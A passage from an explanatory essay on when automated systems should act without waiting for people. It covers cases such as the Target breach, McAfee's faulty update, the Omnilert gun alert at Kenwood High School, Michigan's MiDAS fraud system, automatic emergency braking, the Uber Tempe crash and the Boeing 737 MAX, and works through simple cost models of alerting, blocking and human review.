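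Experts said at the time that most FireEye customers kept automatic deletion off because false detections could halt email and web traffic. The alerts carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought the security team might have taken them for false positives if the system raised alarms often.

The alerts came early enough. Target had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the first theft of data from the network, so a person could have stopped it. The worked example in the previous section assumed that the operator always answers. At a probability of 0.8, doing nothing cost 40, alerting 9 and disconnecting 20. An unanswered alert costs as much as doing nothing, so if the operator answers only a share a of the alerts, the average cost of alerting becomes

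9a + 40(1 − a)

which exceeds 20 when a is below about 0.65. An operator who ignores more than about a third of such alerts makes automatic disconnection the cheaper policy, even though a fifth of the disconnections would be mistakes.

Automatic deletion might not have saved Target. It might have removed the software that the FireEye system recognised, but the attackers were already inside the network and could have tried something else.

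### A block that disabled the computers it protected

The antivirus company McAfee made the opposite mistake on 21 April 2010, when it sent customers an update that identified svchost.exe, an essential Windows program, as a virus. The antivirus software then tried to quarantine or destroy the file. Krebs on Security (2010) reported the same day that computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 were restarting endlessly or losing their network connections.

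Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, relayed reports of networks with thousands of dead machines and of organisations that had closed until they could fix their machines. Police in Kentucky had problems, and several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away non-trauma patients, according to eWeek. McAfee said the update had affected less than 1% of its business customers.

McAfee's customers had trouble reversing the quarantine, although quarantine is supposed to be reversible because the software moves a file instead of erasing it. The central tool that had helped to spread the faulty update over the network could not deliver the correction, because the affected machines had lost their network connections. In most cases, staff had to go to each computer, start it in a special mode and copy the missing files back. One of Bruneau's readers expected to walk to 1,000 machines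 with a USB stick.

McAfee had tested the update, but Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* reports that the company admitted its tests had not covered Windows XP Service Pack 3 together with one version of its own product. More tests on other configurations would not have revealed the fault. Another of Bruneau's readers sent each update to a small evaluation group before the rest of the organisation, and said this had served them well.

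A confidence threshold would probably not have prevented either failure, because the software reported a definite detection in both cases, correctly at Target and wrongly at McAfee's customers. The failures differ more in how much time people had to correct them. Target's staff had days to act on the alerts, whereas the McAfee update reached many machines before anyone knew it was faulty.

### Two wrongful blocks in 2026

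On 30 April 2026, Microsoft's antivirus software, Defender, made an error similar to McAfee's. After an update, it flagged two DigiCert root certificates as malicious and removed them from some machines. Computers rely on root certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine, and Notebookcheck notes that virtually every Windows machine has these two.

Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, traces the error to a real attack. Criminals had obtained a different kind of certificate from DigiCert, and Microsoft's hurried attempt to detect those certificates was too broad. This time the machines could still receive updates. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, told DigiCert's customers that a corrected update should restore the certificates automatically. The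 update could not help organisations that had already mistaken the alerts for an infection and rebuilt whole systems.

Undoing a decision does not always undo its effects. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, ran part of its own system on Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, an automated action by Google wrongly suspended Railway's account and many others, and Google did not contact the customers first. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the outage from Railway's side.

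Railway's monitors raised the alarm at 22:10 UTC, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29. (The report dates the suspension to 22:20, which doesn't fit with failures that began ten minutes earlier.) But the servers had stopped and the disks were inaccessible, and each had to be recovered separately. The customer software that Railway ran on its own machines and on Amazon's cloud kept working, but Railway used routing information from Google Cloud to direct visitors to it. When Railway's stored copies of that information began to expire at 22:35, this software became unreachable too.

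As Railway's system restarted, it sent so many requests to GitHub, a service where developers keep their code, that it set off another automatic defence. GitHub began limiting the requests, which blocked some logins. Railway said the whole outage lasted about eight hours, although the suspension ended less than 20 minutes after its monitors noticed the problem.

In the worked example, a quickly reversed cut-off did little harm because the operator could reconnect a healthy controller and carry on. At Railway, the harm from a needless cut-off went far beyond the time it took to reverse. InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had not publicly explained the suspension, so outsiders cannot tell what triggered it or whether a human reviewer would have caught the mistake.

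### Designs between an alert and a full block

A system can limit the damage from a wrongful block by restricting less. For example, containing a user on protected devices disrupts that person's work less than disabling the account everywhere.

A dispute over Google accounts in November 2026 shows the appeal and limits of blocking a single service rather than a whole account. Google's systems for detecting hijacked accounts disabled a developer's whole account, which the company called "a mistake on our part". Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that another developer argued that Google should block individual services instead. His frozen payments account had also stopped his advertising income. Google said it already blocks individual services, after a warning, when someone misuses its AI products. A hijacker is harder to contain that way, because anyone who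 controls a person's email can use it to reset their other passwords.

Google also promised to let more people recover accounts themselves by text message. It restored the first developer's account within a day, but his post had reached millions of people and a Google employee had replied in the discussion. As Sharma points out, most people have only an appeal form.

A time limit caps the harm when nobody is available to reverse a mistake. Suppose a needless disconnection does 1 unit of harm to the water plant for every minute it lasts. If the software reconnects the controller after 5 minutes, the harm is at most 5, which gives the previous section's threshold of 0.33 for disconnecting first. With a 20-minute limit and the same harm of 10 from delay, the threshold rises to 20 / (20 + 10), or 0.67. These figures assume that someone investigates before the time runs out, since the software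 would otherwise let a real intruder back in. Microsoft's device isolation has such a time limit and releases the device automatically.

Rate limits guard against mistakes that happen all at once. A detector can have a precision of 99% over a year even if all its errors fall on one morning, as they would after an update like McAfee's. Suppose a faulty update made the detector flag all 200 of the plant's controllers. If the engineers had capped automatic disconnections at three an hour, the software would disconnect three and refer the other 197 to staff. The cap would also slow the response to a real attack on all 200, and an attacker might use it up by triggering false alarms. One compromise is to let the software exceed the cap once a person confirms the attack is real.

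Automatic reversal goes further by having the system check the effects of its own action. Network engineers use a version of this when a change might lock them out of a distant router. The router applies the new settings, waits a few minutes for the engineer to confirm them, and goes back to the old ones if no confirmation arrives. After quarantining a file, security software could likewise test whether the computer still starts and reaches the network, and put the file back if not. The computer has to be able to do this by itself. McAfee's customers had a central tool for sending out corrections, but it depended on the network connections that the quarantine had broken.

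## People who receive the alerts

An alert changes nothing by itself, so designers treat it as a mild response, but the people who receive it may take drastic action or fail to act when they should. Staff at Target ignored correct alerts. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, a principal passed on an alert that colleagues had already found to be wrong, and police held a teenager at gunpoint.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

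Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a commercial system that searches security camera footage for objects that look like guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes two rounds of human review. When the software's estimate passes a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it. The school district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it, which should end the response. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025).

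On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged him. A lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026 alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. A company spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that Omnilert's staff reviewed an image of "what appeared to be a firearm" and forwarded the alert.

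- **7:04 p.m.** The district received the alert. It went to 15 people in all, five in the school system and ten in the county police department.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two senior school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the police department reviewed it, saw no threat and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** Kenwood's principal reported the original alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.
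- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told The Banner that several officers pointed their guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car, searched him and found only the empty bag. The lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated how a cancelled alert had reached the police. The Banner reports that the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text, which the Inspector General thought someone zooming in on a phone could easily miss. The principal noticed it only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

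According to the lawsuit, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original footage. A screenshot doesn't change when a reviewer cancels the alert it came from. The first officer, responding to a report of a person with a weapon, arrived 17 minutes after reviewers had cancelled the alert that led to the report.

### "Did what it was supposed to do"

The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by alerting staff, who then worked to verify it. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports both statements.

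They are fair as a description of the first two minutes. The Inspector General found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the thousands of alerts that still reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Out of every 10,000 objects flagged, then, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed the police. Guns are so rare at schools that any detector watching some 9,500 cameras would produce mostly false alarms. (The lawsuit puts the share of false positives above 99%, but Matthews points out that some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.)

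A system that works this way needs a plan for what every recipient will do with a false alert, since nearly all of its alerts will be false or harmless. Baltimore County's plan covered the safety staff who review alerts but was much weaker for other recipients.

The alert went to 15 people before the district's reviewers had reached a decision. Suppose 12 of them had no part in that decision, and each had a one in a thousand chance of mistakenly passing on a cancelled alert. The chance that at least one would do so is

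1 − 0.999¹² = 0.012

or 1.2% per alert, which comes to about 12 mistaken reports in every 1,000 cancelled alerts. The one in a thousand is invented, and the real rate was presumably lower, but the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of recipients. People who receive an alert only for awareness add to that risk without helping anyone to decide. They could receive it after the review, or not at all.

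The cancellation was also less prominent than the alarm. The alarm came with a video and a picture that the principal could enlarge, while the cancellation was a line of text elsewhere on the phone. Omnilert could put the word "cancelled" across the image so that anyone who opened the old link would see it.

Matthews says Omnilert's notifications can include footage, enlarged images and the alert's status, but does not mention a confidence score. Adding one might have made things worse, because a principal who saw "90%" would have had even more reason to call the police, although fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts sent to the district needed a police response. Showing the principal that track record next to the picture would have been more useful.

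The cancelled alert still went further because the principal contacted the resource officer directly, which no setting in Omnilert could block. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the Inspector General's warning that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The police therefore need a check of their own as well.

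The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The other main recommendation was training twice a year. The district has emphasised training, and retrained all its administrators within weeks. Training is a weaker remedy than the first two, which would change the system, because it relies on a principal remembering a procedure on the rare evening when it matters. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before turning the system on, but the investigators found no attendance logs to confirm this.

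Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The Inspector General found no bias in the software, which looks for objects and does not consider race or gender. The investigators concluded that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as to the bag. Omnilert's spokesperson had blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025). Davis also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding about the software does not resolve that question, because the principal made the decision to call.

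Raising Omnilert's alert threshold would reduce false alerts, but the software could then miss more guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing the company, alleging that its software was running and missed the gunman's pistol. The claim has not been proved in court. Because people can die if the software misses a gun, a low threshold is defensible at a school, provided that a false alert does little harm.

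### Ignoring alerts and trusting them too much

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after receiving many of them, especially when most are useless. Hospitals and clinics have measured it best, because their software records every warning and what the doctor did about it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and a further 10% less likely with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

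Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians responded less to a new alert over time, and no effect of workload itself. If that holds elsewhere, repeating an alert reduces responses more than growing familiarity with it does. A water plant whose detector flags the same maintenance script every night would do well to stop the repeats first, perhaps by combining them into one weekly notice. The study was observational, though, and clinicians may have rejected the additional reminders because they were less relevant.

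The opposite problem is automation bias, the excessive trust that the EU's AI Act calls on designers to guard against. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of cancer risk. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

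| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study included far more wrong suggestions than a working product would give, and the readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Even so, the effect of the wrong suggestions was so large that it is hard to treat a reviewer's agreement as independent confirmation.

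This matters for the cost of asking a person. The worked example for the water plant assumed a reviewer who is always right. Suppose instead that the operator approves every correct proposal to disconnect a controller but catches only a share g of the mistaken ones. The expected cost of asking becomes

r + pd + (1 − p)(1 − g)F

where, as before, r is the cost of a review (1), d the cost of delay in a real attack (10), F the cost of a needless disconnection (100) and p the probability of an intruder. At p = 0.6, asking a perfect reviewer costs 7. With g at 0.2, roughly the inexperienced radiologists' rate, it costs 39, against 40 for disconnecting without asking and 30 for doing nothing. The plant would be paying for a review that is barely better than no review. With g at 0.455, asking costs 28.8, slightly less than doing nothing.

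Alert fatigue and automation bias may have a common cause. People seem to adjust how carefully they check a system to its past accuracy, which is usually reasonable. But operators stop looking carefully both when a detector is nearly always wrong, and so miss real attacks, and when it is nearly always right, and so approve its mistakes. Improving a detector can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

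### When silence counted as guilt

In Michigan, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency built a system in which the people best placed to correct an error were the people it accused. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, started work in October 2013, and until 2015 it could find that someone had committed fraud without any member of staff looking at the case. The federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) sets out the process as the accused claimants described it:

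1. The software compared what a claimant had reported with records from employers and other sources, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many of these went to an online account that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits.
3. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software found that they had committed fraud. Some answers led to the same result.
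4. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Some discrepancies came from how the software averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread that pay evenly over every week of the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Spread evenly, her pay comes to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked during the eight weeks when she said she was unemployed.

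The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount, plus interest. A claimant wrongly accused over $3,000 in benefits might owe $15,000 in repayment and penalties before interest.

According to Charette (2018) in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency's review of the cases showed that most of the fraud findings were wrong. The software alone had decided 40,195 cases, and 85% of its fraud findings, about 34,000, were incorrect. An earlier review of 22,427 such cases had put the figure at 93%. In another 22,589 cases a person had some involvement, and 44% of those findings were incorrect.

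Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of the rest, but that may overstate what the staff contributed, because the cases that reached them could have been different to begin with. Even with staff involved, 44% of fraud findings were wrong, so the case for relying on human review is weak. Staff who receive a case already marked as fraud, with a discrepancy on the screen and no answer from the claimant, are in much the same position as a radiologist shown a wrong suggestion.

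The designers' mistake about silence can be stated exactly. A failure to answer is evidence of fraud only to the extent that guilty people fail to answer more often than innocent ones. Suppose 10% of flagged claimants have committed fraud. If 80% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent never see the questionnaire, then 10% of those who stay silent are guilty, exactly as before. If 90% of the guilty stay silent and only 60% of the innocent do, the probability of guilt given silence is

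(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.14

Even on that generous assumption, six out of seven people who failed to answer would be innocent. MiDAS treated all of them as guilty.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a fair chance to respond. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, when some claimants had been waiting seven years or more.

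MiDAS does not fit the rule of thumb about low confidence, because the agency did not treat its software as unsure. Each mismatch was a reason for doubt, which the questionnaire was meant to resolve. But when someone did not answer, the default was the most disruptive response available, so the questionnaire gave innocent people very little protection.

### Making a review count

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green also argues that a nominal reviewer can make matters worse by making a flawed system look legitimate and shifting the blame for its errors onto the reviewer. MiDAS's 44% supports the first claim. Kenwood is partly a counterexample, since the people assigned to review the alert got it right in two minutes. They had a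 picture, the training to judge it and a button that cancelled the alert, but they lacked the power to ensure that the cancellation was followed.

A reviewer's decision needs to bind the people who receive the alert next, or at least reach them. The plaintiffs' lawyers in Allen's case make the most specific proposals, on the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* page. They propose that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers and tell the officers when a call originated from an AI alert. Anyone who wanted to override a cancellation would need the agreement of designated reviewers. The lawyers represent one side in a lawsuit, but a dispatcher who had checked the alert's status at 7:17 would have learned that it had been canceled eleven minutes earlier. A ban on overriding would go too far, because a principal who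 can see a gun from the window must be able to call the police whatever the reviewers decided.

Reviewers also need evidence that is independent of the model's verdict. At the water plant, an operator who sees only "possible intruder, 0.6" has little basis for judging whether the alert is right. If the alert also shows the commands, the account that sent them and the maintenance schedule, the operator might notice that a contractor was due that night. Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's can reduce automation bias, but it slows the review, so it suits fraud cases better than gun alarms.

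Few organisations know how many mistakes their reviewers catch. Airports measure this by having X-ray machines occasionally add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. A plant could do the same with harmless sessions that the software falsely presents as hijacked, as long as no approval in the test disconnects anything. The share of planted mistakes that operators reject is an estimate of g. If it came out near 0.2, managers would know that their human check catches only about one in five of the software's mistakes. The planted cases also give operators something to find on nights when nothing is wrong.

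The longer each review takes, the fewer alerts a team can handle. If a careful review takes six minutes and 30 alerts arrive in an hour, three people have to work without a break. Average alert rates understate the problem because alerts tend to arrive together. During a power cut in San Francisco, for example, many of Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for help to its remote staff at once. When a queue builds up, reviewers have to spend less time on each case or leave some unanswered, and if the organisation hasn't decided which it prefers, that choice will be made during the emergency.

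The design also has to cover cases where nobody responds to the alert. A benefits agency can handle these nearly harmlessly by imposing no penalty until a staff member has reached the claimant and examined the records. If the claimant did commit fraud, the agency loses some time and perhaps some money, most of which it can pursue later. The US Supreme Court required something close to this for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which held that the government must offer a hearing before cutting them off. Unemployment claimants in Michigan would have been far better off if their cases had gone to a staff member when they didn't respond.

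A school has no harmless response to a gun alert that nobody has reviewed, because the gun may be real, but it can choose a response that is tolerable if the alert is false. Omnilert reportedly detected a gun at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* records that police searched the school while students waited in a supervised area. The officers found no weapon, and the students returned to normal activities.

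## Automatic braking and flight control: acting on a doubtful signal

The reviewers at Kenwood High School needed two minutes to cancel a false alert. A car about to hit someone has a second or two, so its software has to decide whether to brake before a person can respond to a question. Designers therefore have to build the safeguards against false alarms into the action itself, by setting how much evidence triggers it, how strong it is and how easily a person can stop it.

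### How automatic emergency braking works

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) relies on the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary lorry 40 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. A typical system works in stages:

1. Radar, cameras or both track the objects ahead, and software predicts which of them the car will hit.
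2. When the time to collision falls to around 2.5 seconds, the car warns the driver with a sound and a light.
3. Some cars then brake lightly, which takes off a little speed and gets the driver's attention.
4. If the driver still does nothing, the car brakes hard.
5. If the driver brakes too gently, the car adds force.

The latest moment to brake depends on speed. With a steady deceleration a, a car moving at speed v needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. Dividing that by v gives the shortest time to collision at which braking can still prevent the crash:

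shortest time = v / 2a

Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 9 metres per second squared. To stop in time, a car travelling at 22 mph must start braking at least 0.6 seconds before it would reach the object. This rises to 1.1 seconds at 45 mph and 1.5 seconds at 62 mph, plus a fraction of a second in each case for the brakes to build up pressure. At 62 mph, the object is still 43 metres away when the 1.5 seconds begin and has more time to move out of the car's path, so a fast car has to brake on weaker evidence than a slow one.

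Many cars check one kind of sensor against another. Radar measures distance and speed well, but a steel plate in the road can reflect it as strongly as a car does. A camera can show that the plate is flat, but it works poorly in darkness and glare. Braking only when both detect an obstacle prevents many false alarms, but the car may then fail to brake for a pedestrian whom only one of them detects.

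### What the US rule requires

The US standard for AEB is FMVSS 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets out four requirements for new cars and light trucks:

- The warning and the brakes must work at speeds from 6 to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead, and from 6 to 45 mph for a pedestrian.
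- In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the test vehicle or the pedestrian dummy. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark.
- The car must pass two tests for false activation.
- The car must tell the driver if a fault or a blocked sensor means that AEB no longer meets the standard.

In one false-activation test, the car drives at 50 mph towards a steel plate like those that cover trenches at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two cars parked in the lanes on either side. The car should not brake in either test, but the standard allows up to 0.25 g of deceleration beyond whatever the driver applies (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, wanted the standard to allow no extra deceleration. NHTSA replied that braking below this limit is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

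NHTSA accepts that the two tests are only a baseline. By the rule of three, even 300 clean runs over steel plates would be consistent with a car that brakes needlessly at one plate in 100, and the runs would provide no evidence about bridges, shadows or bends.

Carmakers argued that the ban on contact would itself cause false alarms. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, proposed that at higher speeds a car be allowed to hit the pedestrian dummy at up to 25 km/h (16 mph), so that the software could reach higher confidence before braking. The formula above suggests that this would add only 0.16 seconds for gathering evidence at 60 km/h, because a car that has to stop completely must brake 0.93 seconds before impact and one that may hit the dummy at 25 km/h must brake 0.77 seconds before. NHTSA rejected the proposal, saying that no speed is acceptable for hitting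 a person.

NHTSA amended the standard in November 2024, in a document with the same title, but kept the main requirements. It clarified the rules for warning signals, corrected a pedestrian test and declined to allow cars several attempts at each test. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, describe how litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect.

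On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline of its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and its dangers. The 2029 deadline remains the law until the agency adopts the change. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

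In 2024, NHTSA defended the original deadline by pointing to a car that met the performance requirements and cost less than the market average. That example shows the standard is achievable but leaves open how often a car built to meet it would brake unnecessarily.

Most new cars already have some form of AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have met a voluntary 2016 pledge. The pledge requires much less than the federal standard. A car can meet the pledge's braking requirement by slowing by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph.

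### Crashes prevented and braking for no reason

IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, estimates that automatic emergency braking (AEB) cuts crashes into the vehicle ahead by 50%, and that pedestrian AEB cuts pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. NHTSA expects its AEB rule, FMVSS 127, to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Pedestrian AEB works less well in the dark, when about 77% of pedestrian deaths happen. When IIHS rated 114 systems from the 2023 model year at night, only 12 avoided the pedestrian dummy in every test.

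Drivers call the opposite error phantom braking. NHTSA's largest completed investigation of it in recent years covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 driver complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, but no crashes or injuries. The complaints to the agency accounted for a small share of the recorded incidents.

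The agency closed the case in June 2026 because it saw little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had changed the software in early 2022. The agency counted 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the closure, according to Sina Finance (2026).

Honda has faced similar investigations. By April 2024, NHTSA had 1,294 complaints in a case covering nearly 3 million cars, according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024). In a separate case about the Honda Insight and Passport, the company knew of 412 possibly relevant reports. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many customers told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the fault, and braking for a shadow leaves little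 evidence for a mechanic to examine.

The two errors can be roughly compared as yearly rates per 1,000 vehicles. The United States has about 250 million cars and light trucks and had nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving them in 2019, or about 9 per 1,000 vehicles. Halving that rate would prevent 4 or 5 crashes per 1,000 vehicles a year. Tesla's 25,731 reports come to 37 per 1,000 cars over about five years, or roughly 7 a year. Reports of needless braking in these cars therefore outnumber the crashes AEB might be expected to prevent, and some drivers will not have reported it. But a frightening moment is much less serious than a crash, and the investigation recorded no crashes from the needless braking. The trade-off looks clearly worthwhile, at least for cars with an attentive driver who can press the accelerator when the car slows for no reason.

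### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. One employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

The table shows how the software interpreted her at each stage. The last column is a rough estimate of the steady braking that would have stopped the car in time, calculated as v / (2t), where v is the car's speed and t is the time left before impact.

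| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 0.2 g |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving | 0.2 g |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | 0.25 g |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and travelling along the next lane | 0.3 to 0.4 g |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane | 0.4 g |
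| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | 0.7 g |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 0.8 g |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it used a default for the new category, such as treating an unknown object as stationary. Although the software had no stable classification for her, its sensors had been detecting something in the road for more than four seconds.

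The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to respond to an emergency with "action suppression", a one-second pause before any braking. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told NTSB that it had added the pause because false alarms might make the car swerve or brake violently. Other drivers had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, which gave Uber some reason to worry about sudden braking, although NTSB does not attribute those crashes to needless braking.

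The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the software did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when doing so could prevent a collision altogether. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Braking at the software's maximum of 0.71 g from the moment it predicted the collision would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph. Most of the chance to save her was gone before the pause began. Braking at about 0.25 g starting four seconds before impact would have been enough, and NHTSA accepts about that much braking as harmless in its false-activation tests.

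Uber's design made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, yet the software did not alert her when the pause began. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Over the whole drive, she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of them. She had completed the same route 73 times, and repeated uneventful trips lead people to stop watching.

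The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car would have missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The comparison counts against Uber's design, although the real odds were probably worse because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace.

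At each point of doubt, Uber's software took the less disruptive option. It treated an unknown object as stationary, waited before braking, and did not alert the operator. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changed, and to brake as hard as it was allowed even if braking could only make a crash less severe. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

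### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed because their software acted forcefully on a false signal. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX's large engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wing stalls. When a sensor indicated a high angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

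MCAS was conventional software, with no machine learning and no confidence estimate. It compared a single sensor's reading with a limit and acted if the reading was higher. The aircraft had a second sensor on the other side of the nose, but MCAS did not check it.

An early version of MCAS was safer. It activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing then extended it to slower flight, where g-forces are low, so it dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The limit applied to each activation, not to the total. If the pilots corrected the movement with the switches on their control columns, and the angle reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS could move the stabiliser by another 2.5 degrees.

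Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it until he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the right one showed about 15.

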